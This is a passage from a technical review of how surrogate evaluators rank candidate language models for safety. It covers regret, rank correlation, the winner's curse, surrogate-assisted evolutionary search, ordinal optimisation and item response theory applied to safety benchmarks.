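A team that plans to re-evaluate $k$ of $n$ candidates can measure the top-$k$ overlap, which is the share of the true best $k$ that are also among the surrogate's best $k$. Random selection gives an average overlap of $k/n$, or 12.5% for five out of forty. Overlap is easy to interpret, but it treats all misses alike. Replacing a model that has an attack success rate of 5.0% with one at 5.1% lowers the overlap as much as replacing it with one at 40%.

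Regret measures what the mistake costs. If $S_k$ is the set of $k$ candidates with the lowest surrogate scores, then

$$\text{regret@}k = \min_{i \in S_k} y_i \;-\; \min_{i} y_i$$

The first term is the true score of the safest candidate on the shortlist, and the second is the true score of the safest candidate overall. With $k = 1$, regret is the safety lost by releasing the surrogate's first choice. With a larger $k$, it is the loss remaining after the team re-evaluates the shortlist and picks the safest model on it. Surrogate 2 ranks B (5%) first and A (2%) second, so its regret is 3 points at $k=1$ and 0 at $k=2$. Picking one of the six candidates at random would give an average regret of 18 points.

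Regret is a standard measure in offline reinforcement learning, where researchers use recorded data to train several policies (rules for choosing actions, such as which medical treatment to recommend) and must pick one without trying them all. *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which deals with healthcare, reports regret and Spearman's correlation. It leaves out mean squared error because the estimated scores only need to correlate with the true ones. *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports regret, Spearman's correlation and absolute error, the last partly because it is a standard measure in the field.

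*Offline Policy Selection under Uncertainty* (2020) suggests measuring regret by each policy's worst outcomes in safety-critical applications, where the average result may not be the right basis.

The table below compares two surrogates that each make one mistake in ranking the six invented candidates. One swaps the two safest models, as Surrogate 2 did, and the other swaps the two least safe.

| Measure | A and B swapped | E and F swapped |
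|---|---|---|
| Kendall correlation | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Spearman correlation | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| AP correlation | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| $Q$, keeping one | 0 out of 5 | 5 out of 5 |
| Regret at $k=1$ | 3 points | 0 points |

To calculate regret or overlap, a team needs the true scores of all the candidates, including those the surrogate rejected. In practice, it can calculate them only for older models that have already had the full evaluation, and it must assume that the result carries over to new models.

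### Similar candidates are harder to rank

That assumption often fails because a surrogate's correlation depends on how much the candidates differ. Suppose the true scores have a standard deviation of $\sigma_y$ and the surrogate adds independent errors with a standard deviation of $\sigma_e$. The Pearson correlation is then

$$r = \frac{\sigma_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_y^2 + \sigma_e^2}}$$

The next table applies this to a surrogate with errors of 4 points, assuming that scores and errors both follow bell curves. The last two columns give the average regret when a team picks one of forty candidates.

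| Spread of true scores | Correlation | Pairs in the right order | Regret with surrogate | Regret with random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 0.93 | 88% | 1.5 points | 21.6 points |
| 5 points | 0.78 | 79% | 2.4 points | 10.8 points |
| 2 points | 0.45 | 65% | 2.4 points | 4.3 points |

The surrogate is equally accurate in all three rows. A developer who checks it on a mixture of strong and weak models may find a correlation of 0.93, then use it on forty checkpoints from one training run, where the correlation may be 0.45. A fair check therefore needs candidates about as similar to one another as the ones the developer will actually choose between. The regret columns are more reassuring, because choosing the wrong candidate makes less difference to safety when the candidates are similar.

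Real benchmarks show the same dependence. Heineman and colleagues measured how far apart models scored on each benchmark, and how much a single model's score fluctuated between its last few checkpoints. The ratio of the two predicted how well small models ranked training datasets for larger ones, explaining 63% of the variation between benchmarks in pairwise accuracy. Neither number predicted this alone. *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?* (2024), an analysis of more than 50 language-model benchmarks, finds that agreement between two benchmarks depends on whether one compares the top 5, 10 or 15 models.

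Most ranking errors involve the candidates that are closest in performance. *STRABLE* (2026), a benchmark for models that learn from tables containing text, derives the Kendall correlation to expect between model rankings from two independent tests of the same size. As the tests grow, the disagreement between the rankings shrinks exponentially, at a rate that depends on the pair of models that is hardest to tell apart.

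*RehearsalBench* (2026), for example, tests how well language models predict the effects of changes in a company. Its ranking of 12 models had a rank correlation of 0.92 with their ranking on real changes. Most models moved by no more than one place, but one fell from second to fifth. The models in fourth to eighth place on the real changes all scored about −1 and were within 0.2 of one another, so small differences could reorder them.

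*RehearsalBench* also includes a trivial baseline that is useful for checking any surrogate. Ranking the models by price put 67% of pairs in the right order, so a surrogate with a pairwise accuracy of 70% would be only slightly better than ranking by price, though well above the 50% expected by chance.

### Small samples

With few candidates, even a worthless surrogate can have a high rank correlation by luck. If the two rankings are unrelated and have no ties, Kendall's correlation averages zero, with a standard deviation of

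$$\sqrt{\frac{2(2n+5)}{9n(n-1)}}$$

If a surrogate ranks candidates at random, the standard deviation of its Kendall correlation with the true ranking is about 0.35 for six candidates, 0.25 for ten and 0.11 for forty. Ten candidates make 45 pairs, but the pairs are not independent, because each candidate appears in nine of them and one lucky placement can put several in the right order at once. With ten candidates, the correlation has to reach about 0.5 before luck becomes an unlikely explanation.

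Comparing two surrogates is harder still. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) tests which of two ways of scoring AI agents agrees better with outside results. One agreed better on every benchmark, but some benchmarks had only six or seven models, and every confidence interval for the difference included zero. The paper treats these intervals as exploratory.

The number of test cases matters as well as the number of candidates. When *RehearsalBench* left out just two of the real changes, both at US banks, the correlation fell from 0.92 to 0.73.

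A team can estimate how much agreement to expect from a short test by drawing random samples of the same length from the full test and measuring how well each reproduces the full ranking. *BenchBrowser* (2026), a tool that searches existing benchmarks for questions relevant to a given use, treats this agreement as a ceiling for other tests of that length. The questions it retrieved often fell far below the ceiling, and the ranking they produced sometimes had a near-zero or negative correlation with the full ranking. *BenchBrowser* suggests that the retrieved questions measured something different, since the test's length didn't explain most of the gap.

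### Using a threshold to decide when to trust a surrogate

Despite these weaknesses, engineers often use rank correlation to decide whether a surrogate can replace true evaluations. lq-CMA-ES, the algorithm that fits linear and quadratic formulas to the scores, uses the surrogate instead of true evaluations only if its rank correlation with recent true scores is high. Otherwise, it evaluates more designs and adds them to the surrogate's data.

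*Adaptive Generation-Based Evolution Control for Gaussian Process Surrogate Models* (Repický, Bajer and colleagues, 2017) tested whether a measure that concentrates on the top is better suited to this job, using 24 functions with 2 to 20 variables. One version of the algorithm used Kendall's correlation to decide how many generations could pass without true evaluations. Another used only the $\mu$ designs that the surrogate ranked highest and added up how many places each was from its true rank. With five or more variables, one of these two versions always had the best average rank among the six algorithms tested, but neither was significantly better than the other. Both were only slightly better than using the surrogate in every second generation regardless of its quality.

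Engineers have also used quality measures to choose between surrogate models during a run. A 2019 study compared measures of accuracy, ranking and selection on ten standard problems and one engineering case, and found that choosing models this way was effective.

The algorithm in *Artificial Neural Networks as Surrogate Models in Black Box Optimization* (Zim and Holeňa, 2026) uses Kendall's correlation to decide how many generations to run on the surrogate alone: four if the correlation is at least 0.75, three if it is at least 0.60, one if it is at least 0.45, and none below that. These thresholds correspond to pairwise accuracies of 87.5%, 80% and 72.5%. The algorithm was not significantly better than any of the four others tested on any function. On Rastrigin's function with five variables, it failed in all 15 runs, while plain CMA-ES succeeded in all 15.

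One possible reason is that the check uses a single generation, which in CMA-ES often contains only about ten designs. A worthless surrogate would pass the 0.45 threshold about 4% of the time with ten designs and about 14% with six. Repický and colleagues reduced this problem by averaging each new error with earlier ones. The check also tests the previous surrogate, which Zim and Holeňa retrain before using it again.

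*Monotone Improvement of Information-Geometric Optimization Algorithms with a Surrogate Function* (Akimoto, 2022) analyses a family of algorithms that includes a version of CMA-ES. If the search would improve on average with true scores, it also improves on average with a surrogate whose Kendall correlation with those scores is high enough, provided that each step is small enough. But the required correlation depends on the problem and is usually hard to calculate, and in some cases it may be 1, which means a perfect ranking. The paper also analyses a measure that is closer to the selection itself. CMA-ES weights each design by its rank, and this measure is the Pearson correlation between the weights from the surrogate and the weights from the true scores.

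## How many ordering mistakes can selection tolerate?

If a surrogate puts three quarters of pairs in the right order (a coin flip would get half) and a team uses it to pick one model out of a hundred, the pick brings on average 71% of the safety improvement that a perfect surrogate would bring. With repeated selection, the same share of mistakes can do almost no harm or ruin the search, depending on which candidates the surrogate misorders and when the team runs the full evaluation.

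### One choice among many candidates

Suppose the candidates' true safety scores follow a bell curve, and the surrogate adds an independent, normally distributed error to each. Let $T$ be a candidate's true safety, measured in standard deviations better than average, and $S$ its surrogate score on the same kind of scale. If the Pearson correlation between them is $r$, then

$$T = r\,S + \sqrt{1-r^2}\;Z$$

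where $Z$ is random noise that has nothing to do with $S$. The team picks the candidate with the highest $S$. Because the choice depends only on $S$, the noise $Z$ of the chosen candidate still averages zero, and its expected true safety is

$$E[T_{\text{pick}}] = r\,m_N$$

Here $m_N$ is the expected maximum of $N$ draws from a standard bell curve. It is 1.54 for ten candidates, 2.16 for forty, 2.51 for a hundred and 3.24 for a thousand.

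Under the same assumptions, pairwise accuracy $A$ determines the correlation:

$$r = \sin\bigl(\pi(A - \tfrac{1}{2})\bigr)$$

An accuracy of 75% therefore corresponds to a correlation of 0.71, and the candidate picked from a hundred is on average 1.77 standard deviations safer than the average candidate. The last column of the table below shows how many randomly chosen candidates the team would have to put through a perfect full evaluation to do equally well.

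| Pairwise accuracy | Correlation | Average safety of the pick | Equivalent full evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 60% | 0.31 | 0.77 | 3 |
| 70% | 0.59 | 1.47 | 9 |
| 75% | 0.71 | 1.77 | 16 |
| 80% | 0.81 | 2.03 | 29 |
| 90% | 0.95 | 2.39 | about 70 |
| 100% | 1 | 2.51 | 100 |

The first improvements in accuracy matter most. Going from 50% to 60% brings 31% of the possible gain, while going from 90% to 100% brings only the last 5%. Most of the pairs that a 90% accurate surrogate gets wrong are close in safety, so confusing them makes little difference.

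Suppose the hundred candidates have attack success rates that average 20%, with a standard deviation of 5 points. The expected rate is 20% for a model picked at random, 7.5% for one picked with a perfect surrogate, and 11.1% for one picked with the 75% surrogate. These figures depend on the surrogate being about equally unreliable for every candidate. If it is badly wrong about a few models, the pick can be worse than the surrogate's average accuracy suggests.

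### The winner's curse

The chosen model is rarely as safe as its surrogate score suggests. Suppose the surrogate is right on average, but its errors have a standard deviation of 5 points, the same as that of the true rates. This gives the correlation of 0.71 used above. The surrogate scores then have a standard deviation of 7.1 points, and the lowest of a hundred is on average 17.7 points below the mean. The chosen model therefore has an average apparent attack success rate of 2.3%, but its true rate averages 11.1%.

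Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder tends to be the one who overestimated the prize the most. The top candidate usually ranks first partly because it is safe and partly because the evaluator's error happened to favor it. On average, a fraction $r^2$ (here, half) of its apparent advantage over the mean is real.

The overstatement grows with the number of candidates, even when the surrogate's accuracy stays the same. With these figures, it averages 5.4 points for ten candidates, 8.9 for a hundred and 11.5 for a thousand.

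The candidate with the lowest surrogate score still has the lowest expected true rate, so the curse makes the score misleading as an estimate but doesn't make the choice wrong. A team that knows $r$ can correct the estimate by shrinking the advantage, which gives $20 - 0.5 \times 17.7$, or 11.1%. Otherwise, it needs a full evaluation of the chosen model. If the full evaluation is noisy and the team reports the lowest of several results, the same problem recurs on a smaller scale, so the final figure should come from a fresh run.

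### Repeated selection with a surrogate of known accuracy

An evolutionary search selects many times, so a surrogate's mistakes can accumulate. The effect of accuracy alone is hard to measure with real surrogates, because two surrogates with different accuracies usually differ in other ways too. *Impact of Surrogate Model Accuracy on Performance and Model Management Strategy* (Hanawa, Harada and Miura, 2025) solves this with an artificial surrogate that compares two designs using their true scores and then reverses the answer with a fixed probability. A surrogate with an accuracy of 0.8 gets 20% of comparisons wrong.

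They set the accuracy to 0.5, 0.6 and so on up to 1.0, and tried three ways of using the surrogate, all with a population of 40 designs:

- **Pre-selection.** The surrogate compares each new design with its parent. If it predicts an improvement, the design gets a true evaluation, and it replaces the parent only if it really is better.
- **Individual-based control.** The surrogate sorts parents and offspring together, and the 20 designs it ranks highest get a true evaluation. The next generation may still include designs that have only a surrogate ranking.
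- **Generation-based control.** The search runs for 30 generations on the surrogate alone. Only then does the design that looks best get a true evaluation.

Hanawa and colleagues tested these on six standard functions, some with a single valley, some with many and some mixed, using 10 and 30 variables. Each run had a budget of 2,000 true evaluations, not counting those used to produce the artificial surrogate's answers. They repeated each setting 21 times and compared the results with a search that had no surrogate. The results below are for 30 variables; those for 10 were similar.

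| Strategy | At an accuracy of 0.5 | As accuracy rises |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-selection | About the same as no surrogate | Improves steadily up to 1.0 |
| Individual-based | As good as no surrogate, or better | Levels off at about 0.7 |
| Generation-based | Worse than no surrogate on five of the six functions | Levels off at about 0.8 |

Re-evaluation explains why a worthless surrogate did no harm in pre-selection. If the surrogate wrongly approves a design, the true evaluation shows that the design is no better than its parent, and the parent stays. If the surrogate wrongly rejects a design, the search misses an improvement, but the population gets no worse. In generation-based control, by contrast, the search relies on the surrogate's predictions for 30 generations before checking them against the true evaluation.

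A calculation also shows why pre-selection kept improving. Suppose 10% of new designs are real improvements. If the surrogate's accuracy is 0.5, 10% of the designs that get a true evaluation are improvements, the same as without a surrogate. The share rises to 21% at an accuracy of 0.7, 50% at 0.9, and 100% at 1.0. The last step raises the share most because, when improvements are rare, even a low rate of false approvals uses up many of the true evaluations.

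Perfect ordering wasn't always best for the other two strategies. Generation-based control did best at an accuracy of 0.9 on four functions and 0.8 on another, and individual-based control did better at 0.9 than at 1.0 on three. Hanawa and colleagues suggest that the mistakes let some inferior designs survive, which keeps the population diverse and can help it escape a poor local optimum. Pre-selection can't benefit from this because it never keeps an inferior design. Most of the differences weren't significant, and a team making a single choice gains nothing from diversity, so these results are no reason to prefer a less accurate safety evaluator.

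The paper compares the strategies at equal accuracy, with extra tests at steps of 0.01 near the crossing points. It recommends individual-based control up to an accuracy of 0.56, generation-based control from 0.57 to 0.99, and pre-selection only for a perfect surrogate. A surrogate only slightly better than a coin flip can therefore speed up a search that relies on it heavily.

These thresholds depend on how the artificial surrogate makes mistakes. Hanawa and colleagues point out that its accuracy is constant and uniform, while a real surrogate usually improves as data accumulate and is less accurate where it has few examples. The artificial surrogate also errs independently in each comparison, so a design that wins one by luck will probably lose the next, whereas a real surrogate that overrates a design does so every time. However, the artificial surrogate confuses an excellent design with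 a terrible one as often as it confuses two similar ones, which most real surrogates don't. The thresholds of 0.7 and 0.8 are therefore a poor guide to how accurate a particular safety evaluator has to be.

### Mistakes that only slow the search

Kramer, in *Linear Evaluation Complexity of Surrogate-Assisted (1 + 1)-EA on OneMax* (2026), analyzes theoretically how a surrogate's accuracy affects the number of evaluations a search needs. In OneMax, a standard test problem, the algorithm has to turn a random string of $n$ zeros and ones into all ones. At each step, it flips each digit with probability $1/n$ and keeps the new string if it has at least as many ones. Without a surrogate, this takes about $e\,n\ln n$ evaluations. Most of them are needed to flip the last few zeros, because a random change seldom flips one of those and leaves the rest of the string unchanged.

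Suppose the string has $i$ ones. Let $p_i$ be the probability that a step improves it, and $\rho_i$ the share of steps that use a true evaluation. The search needs $1/p_i$ steps on average to improve, so the expected total number of true evaluations is

$$E[\text{evaluations}] = \sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\frac{\rho_i}{p_i}$$

If the algorithm runs one true evaluation in every $k$ steps, $\rho_i = 1/k$. If the surrogate recognises an improvement with probability $\gamma$, each $p_i$ falls to $\gamma p_i$. Together, these changes divide the number of true evaluations by $\gamma k$. When $k$ grows in proportion to $\ln n$, the logarithm cancels, and that number grows only in proportion to $n$.

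Kramer checked this by simulation with $\gamma = 0.9$ and strings of 50 to 1,600 digits, averaging 200 runs for each length. The surrogate reduced the average number of evaluations from 456 to 132 for the shortest strings and from 28,831 to 4,971 for the longest. These reductions, by a factor of 3.4 to 5.8, are close to the 3.6 to 6.3 that the formula predicts, although the paper describes the saving as more than tenfold.

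In this model, a mistake only slows the search, because the surrogate can overlook an improvement but never makes the search accept a worse string. According to the formula, even a surrogate with $\gamma = 0.5$ would save evaluations if $k$ is greater than 2. Generation-based control at that accuracy usually did worse than using no surrogate in Hanawa and colleagues' experiments, because its mistakes could move the search in the wrong direction. Kramer's result applies to a safety search only if something prevents unsafe models from replacing safer ones.

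### Wrong rejections and wrong approvals

Two equally accurate surrogates can also err in opposite directions, one approving too many candidates and the other rejecting too many. Naharro, Toharia and colleagues (2024) found that the direction of the mistakes can matter more than their number (*Comparative study of regression vs pairwise models for surrogate-based heuristic optimisation*).

They used differential evolution, an algorithm that compares each new design with one existing design and keeps the better of the two. As in pre-selection, they used the surrogate to choose which new designs received a true evaluation, and the budget was 750 evaluations. They tried five kinds of statistical model, each in one version that predicts scores and another that predicts which of two designs is better. A simple decision tree that predicts the better design was clearly the best, with an average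 place of 1.16 among the ten surrogates and the search without one.

This tree was less accurate than the other models that predicted comparisons. It recognised poor designs well but also rejected many promising ones. Because it rejected so many designs, the budget lasted for more than 300 generations in one sample run, while none of the other searches shown reached 100. The search progressed less per generation but more per true evaluation. The algorithm without a surrogate needed 1,650 evaluations to match the result of that run.

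On one of the test functions, the most accurate surrogate was a decision tree that predicted every new design would be an improvement. Early in the search most of them were, so its predictions were usually right. But it filtered out nothing, and the search went on as if it had no surrogate. A surrogate that rejects every design would instead stop the search. Naharro and colleagues tried to prevent this by giving some rejected designs a true evaluation anyway, and the most successful version favoured designs unlike any already tested.

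A strict surrogate suits a search that can always produce more candidates. A team with forty finished checkpoints can permanently lose a good one if the surrogate wrongly rejects it, whereas a wrong approval requires one more full evaluation.

### False optima

Ordering mistakes are most harmful when they lead the search toward a bad solution. In *A framework for evolutionary optimization with approximate fitness functions*, Jin, Olhofer and Sendhoff (2002) found that an evolutionary search converges to the wrong place if its surrogate has a false optimum, a solution that scores best on the surrogate but not on the real fitness function.

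Jin and Sendhoff's patent application *Approximate fitness functions* (2002) describes such experiments in more detail. They trained a neural network on 600 designs from an earlier search on the two-variable Ackley function, whose true minimum is at (0, 0). The earlier search had sampled some areas much more densely than others, and the network produced a false minimum near (1, −4). A new search that used only the network went to this false minimum. On the two-variable Rosenbrock function, the network's lowest point was in an area where the true values are very high.

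Adding 150 random designs to the training data removed the false minima from both functions. With twelve variables, the network fitted 1,000 designs from earlier searches and 450 random ones well, but the search still converged to the wrong place on both functions. Random designs can cover a plane fairly well, but 450 are very sparse in twelve dimensions.

Average accuracy can't reveal this problem, because a surrogate could order 95% of the pairs in its training data correctly and still be badly wrong in one part of the search space. Random mistakes tend to cancel out over many generations, but a search that relies on the surrogate moves towards the part where it is badly wrong.

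The remedy was to give some designs in each generation a true evaluation. Jin and Sendhoff tested this on the twelve-variable Ackley function, averaging ten runs of an algorithm that makes twelve designs per generation and keeps three. The search succeeded only if at least nine of the twelve designs got a true evaluation when those designs were chosen at random. According to Jin and Rasheed's summary, about half was enough when the designs chosen were the ones the surrogate ranked highest.

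Retraining the network on the new results helped further. The score for the search's best design was then correct with only two true evaluations per generation, though the search still needed about six to find a good design. On the twelve-variable Rosenbrock function, the search needed six true evaluations per generation without retraining and five with it.

These proportions come from two test functions and a small neural network. In the same document, Jin and Sendhoff made the share of true evaluations rise and fall with the network's recent error, and used this method to optimize the shape of a turbine blade. The search matched the result of a search without a surrogate and took over 30% less computing time, a modest saving compared with those on many test functions.

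### Choosing which candidates to re-evaluate

The obvious strategy is to re-evaluate the candidates that the surrogate ranks highest, which finds overrated candidates because they are near the top. Jin and Rasheed list several alternatives. A team can test one candidate from each group of similar ones, the candidates the surrogate is least certain about, or those that might be excellent if the surrogate has underrated them.

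*Efficient Evolutionary Optimization Using Individual-based Evolution Control and Neural Networks* (Gräning, Jin and Sendhoff, 2005) compared four strategies on three ten-variable functions, with 20 runs each and 1,200 true evaluations per run. Three strategies made twelve designs per generation and re-evaluated six, choosing either the highest-ranked overall, the most typical of each group, or the highest-ranked of each group. The fourth, a form of pre-selection, made 24 designs, re-evaluated the twelve most promising, and took parents only from those twelve.

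Pre-selection was the most stable of the four strategies. On the Ackley function, it beat the search without a surrogate in almost all of the 20 runs, while the results of the other strategies varied widely. This agrees with the protection that Hanawa and colleagues described, since no design became a parent based only on the surrogate's estimate. The surrogate still has to be good enough to help. On the Rosenbrock function, none of the four strategies significantly improved the search until the researchers also optimised the neural network's structure.

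Another approach is to re-evaluate only candidates whose order is in doubt. Volz, Rudolph and Naujoks (2016), in *Surrogate-Assisted Partial Order-based Evolutionary Optimisation*, used a surrogate that gives each prediction $s_i$ a margin of error $u_i$. One of their rules accepts that candidate $i$ is better than candidate $j$ only if the two intervals don't overlap:

$$s_i + u_i < s_j - u_j$$

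If each interval contains the true score with probability $1-\alpha$, the order is wrong with probability at most $\alpha$. For example, suppose the surrogate estimates one model's attack success rate at 4% and another's at 12%, both with a margin of 3 points. The intervals don't overlap, so the order is clear without a full evaluation. If the second estimate were 7%, the intervals would overlap, and the team would need to test further.

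Volz and colleagues also note that not every sorting error causes a selection error. They tested their method on 55 problems with two objectives each, and neither it nor an existing form of pre-selection convincingly beat the algorithm without a surrogate. They suspect the predictions were too uncertain. The rule depends on realistic margins of error, and a surrogate that scores a model wrongly may also give that score too small a margin.

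### Why order takes less testing than values

Ordinal optimisation, a theory Ho and colleagues introduced in 1992, deals with choosing from a list using rough evaluations. *Ordinal Optimisation and the Offline Multiple Noisy Secretary Problem* (2021) describes its two principles. The first is that selection by order is robust to noise. The second, called goal softening, is that selection becomes much easier if a team accepts any good candidate instead of insisting on the best.

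Two models with true attack success rates of 10% and 20% illustrate why order is robust. A team sends each model the same number of randomly chosen harmful requests and compares the measured rates.

| Requests per model | Typical error in each rate | Chance of the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 to 4 points | 2.3% |
| 200 | 2 to 3 points | 0.2% |
| 400 | 1.5 to 2 points | 0.003% |

Quadrupling the number of requests halves the typical error in the values but makes a wrong order about 700 times less likely. This is because the typical error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of requests, while the chance of a wrong order falls roughly exponentially.

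This advantage disappears when two models are almost equally safe. If their true rates were 10% and 11%, a hundred requests each would give the right order only 59% of the time, and the team would need about 7,500 requests each to match the 2.3% in the first row. The argument also applies only to random errors, which average out over more requests. Testing with more plain requests won't identify a model that complies only with clever ones.

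### How long should the shortlist be?

The theory also answers a practical question: how many of the surrogate's favourites to re-evaluate. *BOOST* (2025), a method for choosing the size of the battery and solar panels in a small power grid, ranks all the designs with a simple model and runs an accurate one on a shortlist. To set the length of the shortlist, it uses the chance that a list of $s$ designs chosen blindly from $N$ contains at least one of the best $g$, which is

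$$P = 1 - \binom{N-g}{s}\Big/\binom{N}{s}$$

A shortlist picked at random from forty candidates must include 38 models to have a 95% chance of containing the safest one. It needs 18 to have the same chance of containing at least one of the safest five, and 10 for at least one of the safest ten. This reduction comes from goal softening alone, without a surrogate.

A surrogate that is better than chance shortens the list further. *Ordinal Optimisation for the Gaussian Copula Model* (2019) analyses this case for true scores and observations linked in the same way as $T$ and $S$ above. It studies the probability that at least one of the $m$ shortlisted candidates is in a given top percentage. *Ordinal Optimisation and the Offline Multiple Noisy Secretary Problem* shows that this probability depends only on how the two rankings are related, not on the scale of the scores, which is consistent with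 the invariance argument.

The next table applies the bell-curve model to forty candidates and a surrogate with 75% pairwise accuracy. The attack success rates have a standard deviation of 5 points, and the full evaluation has no error. The figures are approximate.

| Models re-evaluated | Safest is on a random shortlist | Safest is on the surrogate's shortlist | Average regret with the surrogate |
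|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 29% | 3.2 points |
| 3 | 7.5% | 56% | 1.2 points |
| 5 | 12.5% | 69% | 0.6 points |
| 10 | 25% | 87% | 0.2 points |
| 20 | 50% | 97% | under 0.1 points |

Re-evaluating the five shortlisted models removes about four fifths of the regret. To do as well without re-evaluation, the team would need a surrogate with a pairwise accuracy of about 89%. Each full evaluation takes six days, so evaluating five models takes one month, compared with eight months for all forty. The shortlist misses the safest model in nearly a third of cases, but in those cases it usually contains one that is almost as safe. It has about a 99% chance of including at least one of the safest five.

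The first few re-evaluations are by far the most useful. Re-evaluating twenty models instead of ten would take another two months and lower the average regret by less than a quarter of a point. A team that only needs a good model can therefore stop early, but finding the very safest one requires testing many more.

Adding candidates is a much weaker remedy than re-evaluating them. *A Sequential Learning Algorithm for Probabilistically Robust Controller Tuning* (2021) includes a theorem that, if the correlation is above zero, adding candidates can bring the chance that a shortlist of any fixed length contains one from a given top percentage as close to certainty as desired. But the number needed can be impractically large. For a single pick to have a 95% chance of being in the safest 5%, the bell-curve model requires about 20,000 candidates at a correlation of 0.71 and about $10^{26}$ at 0.3.

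A team can also divide its effort unequally within the shortlist. Li and Gao (2022), in *Convergence Rate Analysis for Optimal Computing Budget Allocation Algorithms*, study rules for distributing a fixed number of noisy tests so that the best candidate is most likely to come out first. A well-known rule of this kind gives each candidate behind the leader a number of tests proportional to

$$\left(\frac{\sigma_i}{\delta_i}\right)^2$$

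where $\sigma_i$ is the noise in a single test and $\delta_i$ is the candidate's distance from the leader. If two models are equally noisy and trail the leader by 2 and 10 points, the closer one gets 25 times as many tests. Li and Gao proved that two popular algorithms of this type achieve the best possible rate of improvement, both in the probability of choosing correctly and in expected regret.

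Careful testing of the shortlist soon stops being worthwhile for near ties. Separating two models with rates of 5.0% and 5.1% could take hundreds of thousands of requests, and choosing the wrong one would raise the rate by a tenth of a percentage point. Testing the shortlist also can't recover the safest model if the surrogate has screened it out. Under the bell-curve assumption, the safest model usually misses the cut narrowly, so a somewhat longer list would include it. But if the surrogate's scores for the safest model are consistently wrong, a slightly longer list may not help.

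## How does a learned predictor score a model it has not fully tested?

A team can score a new model by giving it a few test questions and comparing its answers with those of models already fully evaluated. Item response theory uses only whether each answer was right or wrong, or safe or unsafe. A newer method compares the content of the answers.

### Item response theory

Item response theory comes from exam design, where it makes scores comparable between people who answered different questions. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, each test-taker has an ability and each question has a difficulty. In a safety test, the test-takers are language models, the questions are harmful requests, and a safe response counts as correct. If model $m$ has ability $\theta_m$ and request $j$ has difficulty $b_j$, the probability of a safe response is

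$$P_{mj} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_m-b_j)}}$$

This probability is 50% when ability and difficulty are equal, 73% when ability is one unit higher, and 88% when it is two units higher. The team estimates the difficulties from the recorded responses of earlier models. A request gets a high difficulty if even fairly safe models complied with it.

Suppose five requests have difficulties of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and a new candidate responds safely to three of them. The standard estimate of its ability is the value at which the expected number of safe responses is also three. That value is 0.59, which gives the candidate a 93%, 83%, 64%, 40% and 20% chance of responding safely to the five requests, respectively.

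The team can now predict the candidate's responses to requests it has never seen. If the full evaluation has 200 requests of difficulty −2 and 100 of difficulty 1, the candidate should fail about 14 of the first group and 60 of the second, an attack success rate of 25%. This is lower than its 40% failure rate on the five tested requests because those were harder on average than the full set. With only five answers, the standard error of the ability is large, about 1.1, and one standard error either way gives attack success rates from 13% to 39%.

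The Rasch estimate of a candidate's ability depends only on how many of its responses were safe, not on which requests they answered. If every candidate gets the same requests, ranking by ability therefore gives the same order as counting safe responses. In that case, the Rasch model improves the values but can't improve the order.

The two-parameter model can change the order. It multiplies $\theta_m - b_j$ by a discrimination $a_j$, which is high if the request separates safer models sharply from less safe ones, so safe responses to those requests count for more. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) fitted both versions to eight safety benchmarks, using responses from up to 192 models. Statistical tests rejected the Rasch model on all eight, and discrimination varied about tenfold within each benchmark.

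A team can also use the two-parameter model to choose the requests. The information that a request gives about a model is

$$I_j = a_j^2\,P_{mj}(1-P_{mj})$$

An adaptive test estimates the model's ability, sends the request that is most informative at that ability, updates the estimate, and repeats. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested this on models left out of the fitting. On three of the eight benchmarks, ten adaptively chosen requests ranked these models almost as the full benchmark did, with Spearman correlations of 0.92 to 0.94. The advantage over randomly chosen requests shrank as the tests got longer. With fifty requests, random choice predicted scores at least as well on five of the eight benchmarks.

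*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) found that the benefit of choosing requests adaptively depends heavily on the benchmark. On AIR-Bench 2024, six adaptively chosen requests out of 5,694 gave a rank correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.73 for six random ones. On HarmBench, 17 random requests did slightly better than 17 adaptive ones. On SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test, more than 3,000 adaptively chosen questions reached only 0.82, while the same number of random ones reached 0.97. Both studies ranked models from many developers, so a team choosing among similar checkpoints would probably see lower correlations.

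A predictor may also need more than one ability score per model. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that a single factor explained 47% of the variation in ability between models, and three factors explained 77%. They called the three factors "refusal strictness", "truthfulness" and "contextual harm". Models that did well at refusing harmful requests tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which tests whether a model answers harmless requests that look harmful. A team therefore has to decide which ability it wants before it can rank models.

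### MERGE³: a predictor inside an evolutionary search

*MERGE³* (Mencattini, Minut et al., 2025) used item response theory to speed up the evolution of merged models. An earlier search of this kind tested 1,000 merges on 1,000 maths problems each, which *MERGE³* estimates would take 62 days on one consumer graphics card.

They first cut the test to between 20 and 100 questions, which they chose at random because two more elaborate methods gave no clear advantage.

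The second step was to measure the parents, the models that go into the merge. Here each ability $\gamma_m$ is a list of 15 numbers instead of one, and the probability of a correct answer to question $i$ is

$$P_{im} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\alpha_i\cdot\gamma_m-\beta_i)}}$$

where $\alpha_i$ describes which abilities the question requires and $\beta_i$ is its difficulty. Both come from the published answers of other models on a public leaderboard. Each parent answers the full test once, which gives a good estimate of its ability.

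The third step rests on an assumption. For a merge of two parents, Mencattini and colleagues assume that

$$\gamma_{\text{merge}} = \lambda_1\gamma_1 + \lambda_2\gamma_2$$

They only have to estimate two numbers, instead of 15, from 20 answers. They fit $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ to the merge's own answers, so the abilities don't have to mix in the same proportions as the weights. But the merge's abilities must still be some mixture of its parents', so the formula may not be able to represent a weakness that merging creates and neither parent has.

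The estimated score combines the observed answers with predictions for the remaining questions:

$$\hat{Z} = \frac{n}{N}\,\bar{Y} + \left(1-\frac{n}{N}\right)\bar{p}$$

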